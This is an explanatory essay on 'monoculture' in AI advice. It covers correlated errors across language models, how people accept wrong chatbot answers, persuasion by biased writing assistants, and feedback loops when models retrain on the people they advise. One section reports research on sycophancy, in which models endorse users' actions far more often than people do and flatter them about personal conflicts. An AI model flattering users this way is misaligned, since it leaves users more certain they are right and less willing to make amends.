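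Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market like the one where a shared algorithm underrates some applicants and they lose out everywhere. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants probably did not suit the job, and any sensible ranking would have rejected them, so the 20 percent includes correct rejections as well as shared mistakes.

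In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula for the effective number of judgements, although Spiro reports about 1.3. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

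However, this way of measuring errors exaggerates how similar forecasters are. Spiro subtracts the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", from the forecast. If two people correctly give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, both have an error of −0.5 whenever it lands heads and +0.5 whenever it lands tails. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither has copied the other or made a mistake.

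The questions on Metaculus were more predictable than coin tosses. The site's human crowd had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models (0.16 to 0.18). If we assume that all of the crowd's error was bad luck and subtract that amount from the models' errors, the models' remaining errors have a correlation of roughly 0.5. The three models would then be worth about 1.5 independent forecasters. This estimate is rough because the crowd and the models may have had different information, but it suggests that luck accounts for only some of the shared error.

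Using several copies of one model adds even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet against each other on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, which makes the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single copy (70.2 percent). Raising the number of copies to 40 did not make the market more accurate.

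The copies could see the current price before they bet, so some of their agreement might have been imitation. But when copies of the same model answered separately, their errors still had a correlation of 0.59, which means ten copies provided about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. So most of the agreement came from the shared model and would have occurred even if a cascade had been impossible.

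Mixing four families of small models lowered the correlation to 0.40. At that level, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Spiro found a much higher correlation between three larger models. The two studies used different questions and measured errors differently, but the difference in correlation fits Kim and colleagues' finding that better models have more similar errors.

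Part of the similarity comes from how developers train models, according to Begin and colleagues. In a common late stage of training, developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. In the Tulu 3 family, whose developers released versions from before and after this stage, the training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a large one. It also raised the large model's accuracy from 68 to 78 percent.

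All these studies of shared errors used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found has continued, their remaining mistakes will be even more alike.

### Similar models or hard questions?

The coin example is an extreme case of a more general problem. Students who have never met tend to fail the same difficult exam questions. Models may likewise fail the same questions because the questions are hard, not because the models are alike.

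Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection in detail in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two of them also contributed to other research in this field. Garg worked with Kim on the study of shared errors, and Raghavan helped develop the model in which two hiring firms do worse by sharing an algorithm.

Suppose two models each have a 70 percent chance of being right on every question, and their results are independent. They would both be right on 49 percent of questions and both wrong on 9 percent, so they would have the same result on 58 percent. Now suppose half the questions are easy, with each model right 95 percent of the time, and half are hard, with each right 45 percent of the time. Each model is still right 70 percent of the time overall, and their results on any given question are still independent, but they now have the same result on 70.5 percent of questions. An analyst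 who expected 58 percent would report 12.5 percentage points of excess agreement, all of it due to the mix of easy and hard questions.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a model gets a question right is

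σ(*aθ* + *d*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is higher for easier questions, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability. The researchers applied the formula to each answer option separately, so the method also accounts for tempting wrong options. They then checked whether two models' actual answers still departed from the predictions in the same direction.

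Another study used much the same exam results as Kim and colleagues. Most pairs of models had clearly positive correlations before the study adjusted for question difficulty. After the adjustment, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. This suggests that most of what earlier studies had called monoculture was due to the same questions being hard for different models.

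A second experiment shows why that conclusion may be premature. Jo and colleagues applied the same method to OpenAI's models alone, which probably have similar designs and training data, and found almost no excess correlation. It began to appear among the OpenAI models as other companies' models were added to the sample.

This happens because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample fails a question, the method counts the question as hard and does not treat the shared failure as a sign of similarity. It can identify the difficulty as specific to those models only when a different kind of model is added and gets the question right. The method therefore misses similarity when all the models in the sample are very alike.

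The researchers confirmed this using models whose construction they controlled. They trained 40 random forests, programs that combine many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When the researchers analysed only the forests, they seemed independent. Their similarity became visible when the sample included other kinds of programs, and clearer when the researchers added 25 artificial programs for which every question was equally hard.

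So the small correlations in the first experiment have two possible explanations. The models may be independent once we allow for difficulty, or they may all be so similar that the method can't detect the similarity. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell which is right for the exam results, which cover about 70 models. The results are clearer for the larger set of 451 mostly open models from many contributors. These models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects, but seemed to follow who made the models and what they built them from. The researchers conclude that this set shows some monoculture.

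They also prove that no measurement can determine whether there is a monoculture without a judgement about how much agreement to expect. An analyst can explain away any pattern of agreement by allowing for enough hidden factors, or find monoculture everywhere by allowing for none. They advise analysts to choose the factors for stated reasons, include a wide range of models, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. The figure of 60 percent against 33 fails that check as a measure of how alike the models are, but this does not show that the models are independent.

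### Why hard questions still harm a crowd

Shared errors make a crowd's majority answer less reliable, whatever causes them. Suppose 101 judges have the same abilities as the two models above, so each is right 95 percent of the time on easy questions and 45 percent on hard ones. Among questions of equal difficulty, their errors are independent. The majority is almost always right on easy questions, but it is right only about 16 percent of the time on hard ones, because each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Overall, the majority is right on about 58 percent of questions, which is worse than any single judge.

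If the same judges had been right 70 percent of the time on every question, the majority would almost never have been wrong. The average ability is the same in both cases, so concentrating the failures on particular questions is enough to make the majority less reliable than a single judge. An analyst using item response theory would correctly report no excess correlation between these judges, but that would not make their majority vote any more reliable.

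The cause does matter for deciding what to do. If a question is hard because the evidence is poor or misleading, another model or a person will probably fail too. If it is hard only for the models people use, adding a different kind of judge can help a lot. Suppose people working without AI are right 60 percent of the time on the hard questions, and their errors are independent. A majority of 101 such people would be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all adopted the answers of models with the abilities above, they would lose that advantage.

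So comparing models with people is more useful here than comparing models with each other. The Metaculus results allow a rough comparison, in which the human crowd had about half the squared error of the three models. But that crowd was made up of experienced forecasters, and a typical group of chatbot users may have much less knowledge that the model lacks.

### When each user gets a different answer

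The studies so far gave every model the same question in the same words. Real users mention their own circumstances, and a chatbot may also use details from their earlier conversations. If the answers differ as a result, people who ask the same model do not receive exactly the same signal.

This can help a group even if the advice is no more accurate for any one person. In the bridge example, a hundred people moved halfway towards an AI's estimate, which had a typical error of 4. Suppose half of the AI's squared error now varies independently from user to user, perhaps because each conversation emphasises different costs. That half mostly cancels out when the group's estimates are averaged. But if a flattering AI repeats each user's own estimate, moving towards it leaves the estimates unchanged.

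| AI's answer | One person's error, no shared bias | Group's error, no shared bias | Group's error, shared bias of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 5.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Half its squared error differs by user | 5.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Repeats the user's own estimate | 10.0 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

The flattering AI does the least damage to an unbiased group's average because it gives nobody any new information. For the same reason, it cannot help individuals or correct a bias they share. Different answers are useful to a group only if they contain evidence about the question beyond what the users put in.

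Flattery is common in AI models' answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the charts show differences from the human rate. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.

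The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. Choosing posts this way set the human rate at zero, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between models and individual people, some of whom had presumably taken the poster's side. But a model that reliably matched the forum's verdict would have sided with very few of these posters.

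Flattery affected people's judgement in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with an AI about a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" than those who talked to a critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering version's answers as better and were 13 percent more likely to want to use it again. In another experiment, the effect on people's judgement was about the same whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a person.

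Without a neutral version for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The models may also have changed since. According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic described its later models as "the least sycophantic of any to date".

Two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could ask the same model and each come away more certain of being right, so they would disagree more than before. The model's answers would still be alike, because each tells the user that they did nothing wrong. Across thousands of unrelated quarrels, this tendency could leave many people less willing to apologise.

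Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts and other actions by the user, so we can't tell from their results how often a chatbot would change its answer about solar panels to suit a homeowner. A chatbot that did this could delay a cascade. The owner of House 3 sees two boards for firm A and has heard about a cousin's trouble with it. Suppose the owner tells the chatbot that B seems safer, and the chatbot agrees. If the owner counts that as a second piece of evidence for B, the chances are even again, and the owner can follow the cousin's story and choose B. The neighbours then learn something from the choice, although the owner has counted one story twice. If the owner only asks which firm is better, the chatbot is more likely to give the answer it gave everyone else, and a third board for A goes up.

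## Do people who consult the same model come to think alike?

People often adopt an AI model's answer even when it is wrong, and a short conversation with a model can shift their political and moral opinions. AI help has also made people's stories and essays more alike. But opinions do not always converge. In two experiments that recorded the spread of opinions before and after people consulted a model, the spread grew slightly.

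### How often people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

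In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles in a laboratory, and two-thirds could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. A later online experiment with 450 people tested whether a reward would make people more careful. Some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right.

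| | Laboratory | Online, no reward | Online, reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted by those who asked | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

The 80 percent figure in the last row overstates the harm. It covers only the puzzles for which people chose to open the chat, which in the laboratory was just over half of them. People who agreed with the chatbot would also sometimes have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. A better measure of the harm is that wrong advice lowered the share of right answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent.

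Even this much reliance ties a crowd's answers to the model's. Suppose a large crowd shares one chatbot that is right half the time, and all the puzzles are equally hard. If people behave as they did in the laboratory, 71 percent are right when the chatbot is right and 31.5 percent are right when it is wrong. The majority is therefore right exactly when the chatbot is, even though people ignore it almost half the time. The error correlation between any two people is about 0.16, so a crowd of any size is worth at most about six independent judgements.

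With the reward and feedback, people rejected wrong advice about twice as often and accepted right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart. But when the chatbot was wrong, they were still right about 19 percentage points less often than without it. Among people who had no reward, the shortfall was about 12 points. Most chatbot users also don't get immediate feedback.

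In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 170 of 485 people used the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy did not depend on whether its answers were right. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes.

People may also hold on to their own answer more firmly if they give it first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in only 33 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed. This figure is not directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80 percent, because theirs includes people who would have agreed with the chatbot anyway and because judging faces is a different task. But the result fits the news experiment described earlier, in which people gave an AI's verdict less weight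 if they had already formed an impression.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, to give the advice because it got almost all the questions wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, although all three that the researchers checked failed the hardest question.

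In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, compared with 3 percent for people who could ask the AI. In the conditions without a reward, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

The loss of "I don't know" matters to anyone who learns from other people's answers. In another of the experiments, people without AI answered 68 percent of the questions and got 41 percent of those right. People with AI answered 98 percent and got only 11 percent of those right. Everyone in the cascade model has to choose, but in ordinary life people who know nothing can stay silent, so the choices others see come from people with some evidence. AI advice seems to make people less likely to stay silent when they know nothing, so onlookers see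 more answers but can rely on each one less.

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid people ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one. People then asked the AI less often and were right more often, but they still did worse than people without it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, and "I don't know" became almost as rare as before.

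### What these quizzes leave out

People have little reason to check an answer that is worth a few cents or concerns a turtle's colour. Someone choosing a surgeon or a mortgage has more reason to check, and can also ask a friend, read a second source or postpone the decision. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether theirs looked elsewhere.

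The participants also had little expertise, although this may be realistic, since people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Experts could respond differently.

The experiments show that when an AI's advice is wrong, many people will make the same mistake, whether or not it was reasonable to trust the AI. They don't prove that people are foolish to follow AI advice, because both teams arranged for the AI to be wrong far more often than a current model would be on ordinary questions. It is sensible for someone who has found chatbots reliable on simple puzzles to accept another answer.

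Moral questions are a useful comparison because people already have views on them and can't look up the answer. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked their view on a 100-point scale between the selfish option and the generous one.

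Advice influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable. In a second experiment, some people first saw the AI give absurd advice on other problems. For example, it told one participant to deal with idle teammates by holding daily interpretive dance sessions. These people trusted the AI less, but the researchers found no sign that its later advice on the dilemma influenced them less.

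In a third experiment with 663 people, the AI always recommended the selfish option. It gave some people good reasons, others no reasons, and others ridiculous ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Ridiculous reasons pushed people about seven points towards the generous option.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept advice if it seems good enough. If that is right, people's own knowledge gives a crowd only limited protection against a model's mistakes. People will reject obviously absurd advice, but nearly everyone can accept a plausible mistake, and most of the mistakes a good model still makes are likely to be plausible.

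### Persuasion without convergence

An adviser can move everyone's opinion without making people more like each other. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 10. Their average rating is 4, with a standard deviation of 2, and they all consult a model that favours 8. Their average could rise to 5 in several ways:

| How people respond | New average | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 8 | 5 | 1.5 |
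| Everyone moves up by one point | 5 | 2.0 |
| A random quarter of people switch to 8 and the rest stay put | 5 | 2.4 |

If everyone moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the same position, the gaps between people are multiplied by 1 − *w* and the variance by (1 − *w*)². Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about a third of the way towards human advice. With *w* at one third, the variance would fall by more than half. If everyone instead shifts by the same amount in the same direction, neither the gaps nor the variance changes.

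The last row matters because people rarely respond equally. If a random fraction *f* of people adopt the model's position, at a distance *D* from the old average, the variance changes from σ² to

(1 − *f*)(σ² + *fD*²)

So a model whose position is far from the group's average can make the group more divided by persuading some of its members. If it persuades enough of them, the variance in their positions falls again, reaching zero when everyone agrees with the model.

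The group's average is equally accurate under all three responses. If the right rating was 4, the average is now one point too high in every case. In the last case, the members also disagree more than before, so an observer might think they had judged more independently. Disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a shared adviser has had no influence.

The moral dilemmas fit the last row best. On a scale from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the generous one, the average among people who got good reasons or none fell from 25.3 to 16.9, while the standard deviation rose from 31.5 to 34.8. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way to the selfish end, the standard deviation would have fallen to about 28. Some of the increase may come from the scale, because people who started near the generous end had little room to move except toward the selfish end.

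### Voters who asked a chatbot

In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 people in the United States about four policies each. For each policy, the researchers randomly decided whether a person had to discuss it with a chatbot for at least three minutes before answering. They chose models with extreme positions on the topics but did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Two-thirds of people's messages were requests for information.

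On average, people who had used the chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer the model had given. The effect was 7 points for immigration and 8 for policing. Aldahoul and colleagues found no clear difference between people who followed politics closely and those who did not, or between experienced and inexperienced users of AI.

People typically spent almost four minutes on a question with a chatbot and 16 seconds without one, so some of the change may come from having more time to think. But it is not obvious why thinking longer would alone lead people to the model's view.

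This experiment measured agreement with the model, which can rise while agreement between people falls. Suppose 40 percent of people share the model's view before they consult it and 45 percent do afterwards. The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree then rises from 48 to 49.5 percent. If the share who agree with the model instead grows from 60 to 65 percent, the chance of disagreement falls from 48 to 45.5 percent. Disagreement therefore rises at first when a model moves people toward a minority view, and falls when it moves them toward the majority view.

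### Opinions that come from a writing assistant

People can also pick up a model's opinions without asking for them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant configured to argue that it is, and others one configured to argue that it isn't. The assistants influenced both the posts and the opinions people gave in a later survey.

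*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study later published in *Science Advances*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised tests in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Biased autocomplete suggestions moved participants' attitudes towards the AI's position, and most did not notice the bias or its influence on them.

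The suggestions had more influence as autocomplete than as text to read, so part of the effect comes from writing the AI's arguments into one's own post. Reading them seems to matter too, since Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports a shift even among people who used none of the suggestions. Warnings before or after the task did not reduce the effect, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

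According to the study's summary, attitudes "converged towards the AI's position". This means that people moved closer to the AI, which could happen in any of the three ways in the table above. The summary doesn't show whether they moved closer to each other. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the two assistants shifted people's views in opposite directions, so widespread use of both could drive people apart. Convergence is a risk when many people use the same assistant, or assistants with the same bias.

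An assistant can also make people appear to agree without changing anyone's mind. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines models that draft a social media post from a given argument, or improve the wording of a finished one, as a LinkedIn feature already does. If a model tilts every post a little in one direction, readers will think public opinion leans further that way than it does. Readers who follow the apparent majority are then partly following the model, even if they have never used it.

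### Chatbots compared with deliberation

Some of the influence in these experiments may be good for people. A voter who learns relevant facts from a chatbot has reason to change their mind, and if many voters learn the same facts, they may agree because they are better informed. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to tell good influence from bad by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts with competing views and then answers the survey again.

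Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of the policy topics, and the rest talked about travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

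On average, opinions moved in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. The link was statistically significant for both the questions about American politics and those about chatbots, and conversations about travel produced no such pattern. This suggests that the models mostly passed on information and arguments rather than pushing people in arbitrary directions. The result is weaker evidence that people reached the right answers, because the models may have learned from largely the same experts who prepare the material for deliberative polls. If so, the models and the polls could share those experts' mistakes.

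Unlike most of the other studies, this one also measured whether people became more alike. The deliberative polls reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After conversations with chatbots, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points for political questions and 0.10 for questions about chatbots. The gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly with chatbots. The chatbots' effect on average opinion resembled that of deliberation, but they did not make opinions converge.

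Hewitt and colleagues suggest flattery as a possible explanation. A stranger in a discussion group is more likely than a chatbot to tell someone that they are wrong. The study did not test this, and the evidence that chatbots increased the spread is weak. The spread rose significantly between the first and second surveys, but the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07).

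The six models influenced people in similar ways, with no reliable differences on any of the 12 topics. If the models really are this similar, a group would gain little independence by having its members use different ones. But on average, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

### Stories and essays

The evidence for convergence is stronger in studies of what people write. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had 293 people write very short stories. Some wrote without help, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Readers rated the stories by people with access to AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more similar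 to one another than the stories written without AI.

Here the researchers directly measured the distance between people's work, so the result is about convergence as well as influence. The pattern resembles the effect of recommendations in online shopping. Each writer gets an idea they might not have had, but other writers are getting similar ideas from the same model.

The size of the effect depends on how many people take the suggestions, because two texts share a source only if both writers used it. In the test of metaphors about time, both answers mentioned a river in about 65 percent of pairs of AI answers. If half of all writers took their metaphor from a model, both writers would have done so in a quarter of random pairs. About 16 percent of all pairs would then share the river because of AI, in addition to pairs in which at least one writer thought of it independently.

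The variety of the model's suggestions also matters. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in AI-assisted writing, describes work by Padmakumar and He, who compared writing assistants used for argumentative essays. They found that essays became more or less alike depending on how varied the underlying model's suggestions were. Writing with AI therefore doesn't have to make essays more alike, and developers could reduce the effect by making suggestions more varied.

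Convergence can also be one-sided. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions pulled writing towards Western norms. Indian writers, for example, described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. If the suggestions already match how one group writes, that group has little reason to change, so most of the lost variety comes from other groups.

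People can write similar texts without holding similar beliefs. A writer may accept a model's plot or phrase to save time and still think as before. However, later readers see only the text, and future models, which learn from what people publish, may be trained only on the text too.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of using a model, so they can't show whether effects build up or fade. Records of real behaviour cover longer periods. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Spiro, who measured shared errors between models, also used records of real behaviour to test whether the models' errors had spread to the human forecasters on Metaculus.

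The first test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023, and checked whether it had moved towards the average forecast of the same three models as before. It had, but this could have happened without any influence, because the crowd and the models were both likely to be closer to the truth than the crowd's early forecast. Spiro therefore estimated the two pulls together:

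change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The coefficient β₂ is like the weight on advice, but for the whole crowd. The estimate was 0.023, so the crowd moved 2.3 percent of the way to the models' forecast, after accounting for its movement toward the truth. This was not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.36; 95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.3 percent).

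The test would probably have missed a small effect. Its statistical power, the chance of detecting a true effect as large as the estimate, was 23 percent. Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Still, the interval makes a large effect on this crowd unlikely, at least in the first months after the launch.

The timing is a more serious limitation. The second forecast came about two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people consulted it regularly. The three models came later and produced their forecasts in 2025. Spiro therefore tested for movement towards advice that nobody could have received at the time. ChatGPT's early answers may have had similar biases, but Spiro did not measure them.

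Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead. They get feedback when questions resolve, and as a crowd they were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a minority could copy a model's answers without changing the median much. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject have none of these protections.

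Spiro also found no fall in the variance of the crowd's forecasts across different questions, but this variance does not measure how much individual forecasters agreed with each other on the same question.

The second test compared patterns of bias. Spiro sorted the questions into five subjects, such as health and technology, and measured how far the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of a "yes" in each. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. If forecasters had absorbed the models' biases, the correlation should have risen on later questions, but it fell to −0.28.

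With only five subjects, any one of them can change the whole result. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated technology questions by 25 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the models did. Afterwards it underestimated them by 8 points, but that figure comes from just eight questions. Without technology, the correlation is about 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 after, so the apparent reversal nearly disappears. Spiro also tested the change and found that it could easily be chance.

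Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from the same writing that shaped the forecasters' views. The early correlation of 0.87 is consistent with this, though it rests on the same five subjects. If this is right, looking for movement towards the models could miss an important effect. Someone who already shares a model's bias will not move when they consult it, but they may become less willing to correct their mistake because a seemingly independent source has confirmed it.

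## What happens when models learn from the people they advise?

An AI model that learns from people it has advised can take in its own earlier answers as if they were new evidence. Three recent theories explain how this loop, or people gathering less evidence themselves, could leave a whole population worse informed. The theoretical case is much stronger than the evidence that this has happened. For example, people now post far fewer programming questions in public, but nobody has shown that they know less as a result.

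Suppose ten homeowners have posted about the two solar firms, six in favour of A and four in favour of B. A chatbot trained on these posts recommends A. Ninety more owners take its advice and post that they chose A. The next version trains on 96 posts for A and four for B, so it recommends A much more firmly, although nobody has learned anything new about either firm. In the cascades described earlier, the AI's answer stayed the same, but here it gets firmer with each round of training. If the ninety owners also report how well their panels work, their posts add evidence, but only about A.

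This loop differs from model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses the rarer parts of the original data. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that model collapse is a statistical property of such training. In this loop, people come between one version of the model and the next, and they can check what the AI told them, reject it or add to it.

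### Opinions as averages of other opinions

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, build on a theory of discussion that Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Everyone starts with their own estimate of some unknown number. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. If *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, the new estimate is

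*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*)

As long as information can travel from anyone to anyone else, the estimates normally converge on a consensus, which is an average of the first estimates weighted by each person's influence. The best possible consensus is the simple average, because everyone's first estimate is equally reliable and nobody gets new evidence after the start. The learning gap is the distance between the simple average and the consensus people reach.

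Suppose a town of 200 people starts with an average estimate of 110, and a village of 100 people starts with an average of 80. The best possible consensus is the average of all 300 estimates, which is 100. Any two people are five times as likely to know each other if they live in the same place, and everyone gives their contacts equal weight. Villagers therefore give townspeople 29 percent of their weight, while townspeople give villagers only 9 percent. The town has two-thirds of the people but 76 percent of the influence, which raises the consensus to 102.8.

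Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues add an AI that learns from everyone's current estimates and reports back a single number, *a*:

*a*(*t* + 1) = *k* *a*(*t*) + (1 − *k*) Σᵢ αᵢ *p*ᵢ(*t*)

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *w*ᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*) + *w*ᵢ *a*(*t*)

The training weight αᵢ is person *i*'s share of the AI's training data, and *w*ᵢ is how much weight that person gives the AI's advice. The number *k* is how much of its old answer the AI keeps at each update, so a low *k* means fast retraining. The AI's first answer is an average of the estimates people had before any discussion.

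If everyone has the same training weight, the equations give these results:

| Weight on the AI's advice | Consensus, fast retraining (*k* = 0.1) | Consensus, slow retraining (*k* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 102.8 | 102.8 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 101.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.9 for villagers, 0.1 for townspeople | 103.5 | 100.2 |
| 0.1 for villagers, 0.9 for townspeople | 98.8 | 100.0 |

When the AI is retrained quickly, it makes the consensus worse if the villagers rely on it heavily and the townspeople don't. The villagers stop listening mainly to each other and adopt the AI's answer, which comes mostly from the town. The AI then learns from villagers who repeat the town's views, so the village's own evidence loses influence.

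The developer could try to prevent this by giving the village more training weight. If the villagers relied on the AI completely and the townspeople not at all, a fast-retraining AI would do better than discussion alone only if the town's share of the training weight were below about 48 percent. If instead the townspeople relied on it completely and the villagers not at all, the town's share would have to be above about 62 percent. No single share works in both cases, and the developer may not know which case applies.

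The paper's main theorem generalises this problem. It shows that if retraining is slower than a certain threshold, some range of training weights improves the consensus however much each of the two groups relies on the AI, and across a wide range of segregation levels. If retraining is faster, no range of weights does this, however narrow.

This is a demanding standard, and an AI that fails it may still help in most situations. Even with fast retraining, the AI in the table improves the consensus in two cases out of three. The advantage of slow retraining also depends on the assumption that nobody learns anything new after the start. A slowly retrained AI does well here because its answer stays close to the estimates people had before they influenced each other. If the true number kept changing, that answer would be out of date.

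In this theory, training mostly on the larger group does harm at any speed. If everyone relies on the AI equally and the town has more than 80 percent of the training weight, the AI always widens the learning gap, and more segregation widens it further. When people rely on the AI only lightly, giving the village more than half the weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high ones.

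### One model or several

The theory also compares a single global AI with several local ones. Suppose only the townspeople have evidence on one question, and only the villagers have evidence on another. People without evidence start from an estimate of zero, which pulls the consensus away from the truth. A single AI that uses the same training weights for both questions gives the town the same share of influence on both. Increasing that share moves the consensus closer to the truth on the first question and further from it on the second.

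Two local AIs avoid the conflict because each trains only on the group that knows about its question. In an example with fast retraining, people put a weight of 0.5 on the AI that covers their own group's subject and 0.2 on the other. The village's influence on its own question then rises from 24 to 65 percent, and the town's influence on its question rises from 76 to 90 percent. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that local AIs improve on discussion alone for both questions, and that a single global AI does worse than the local AIs on at least one.

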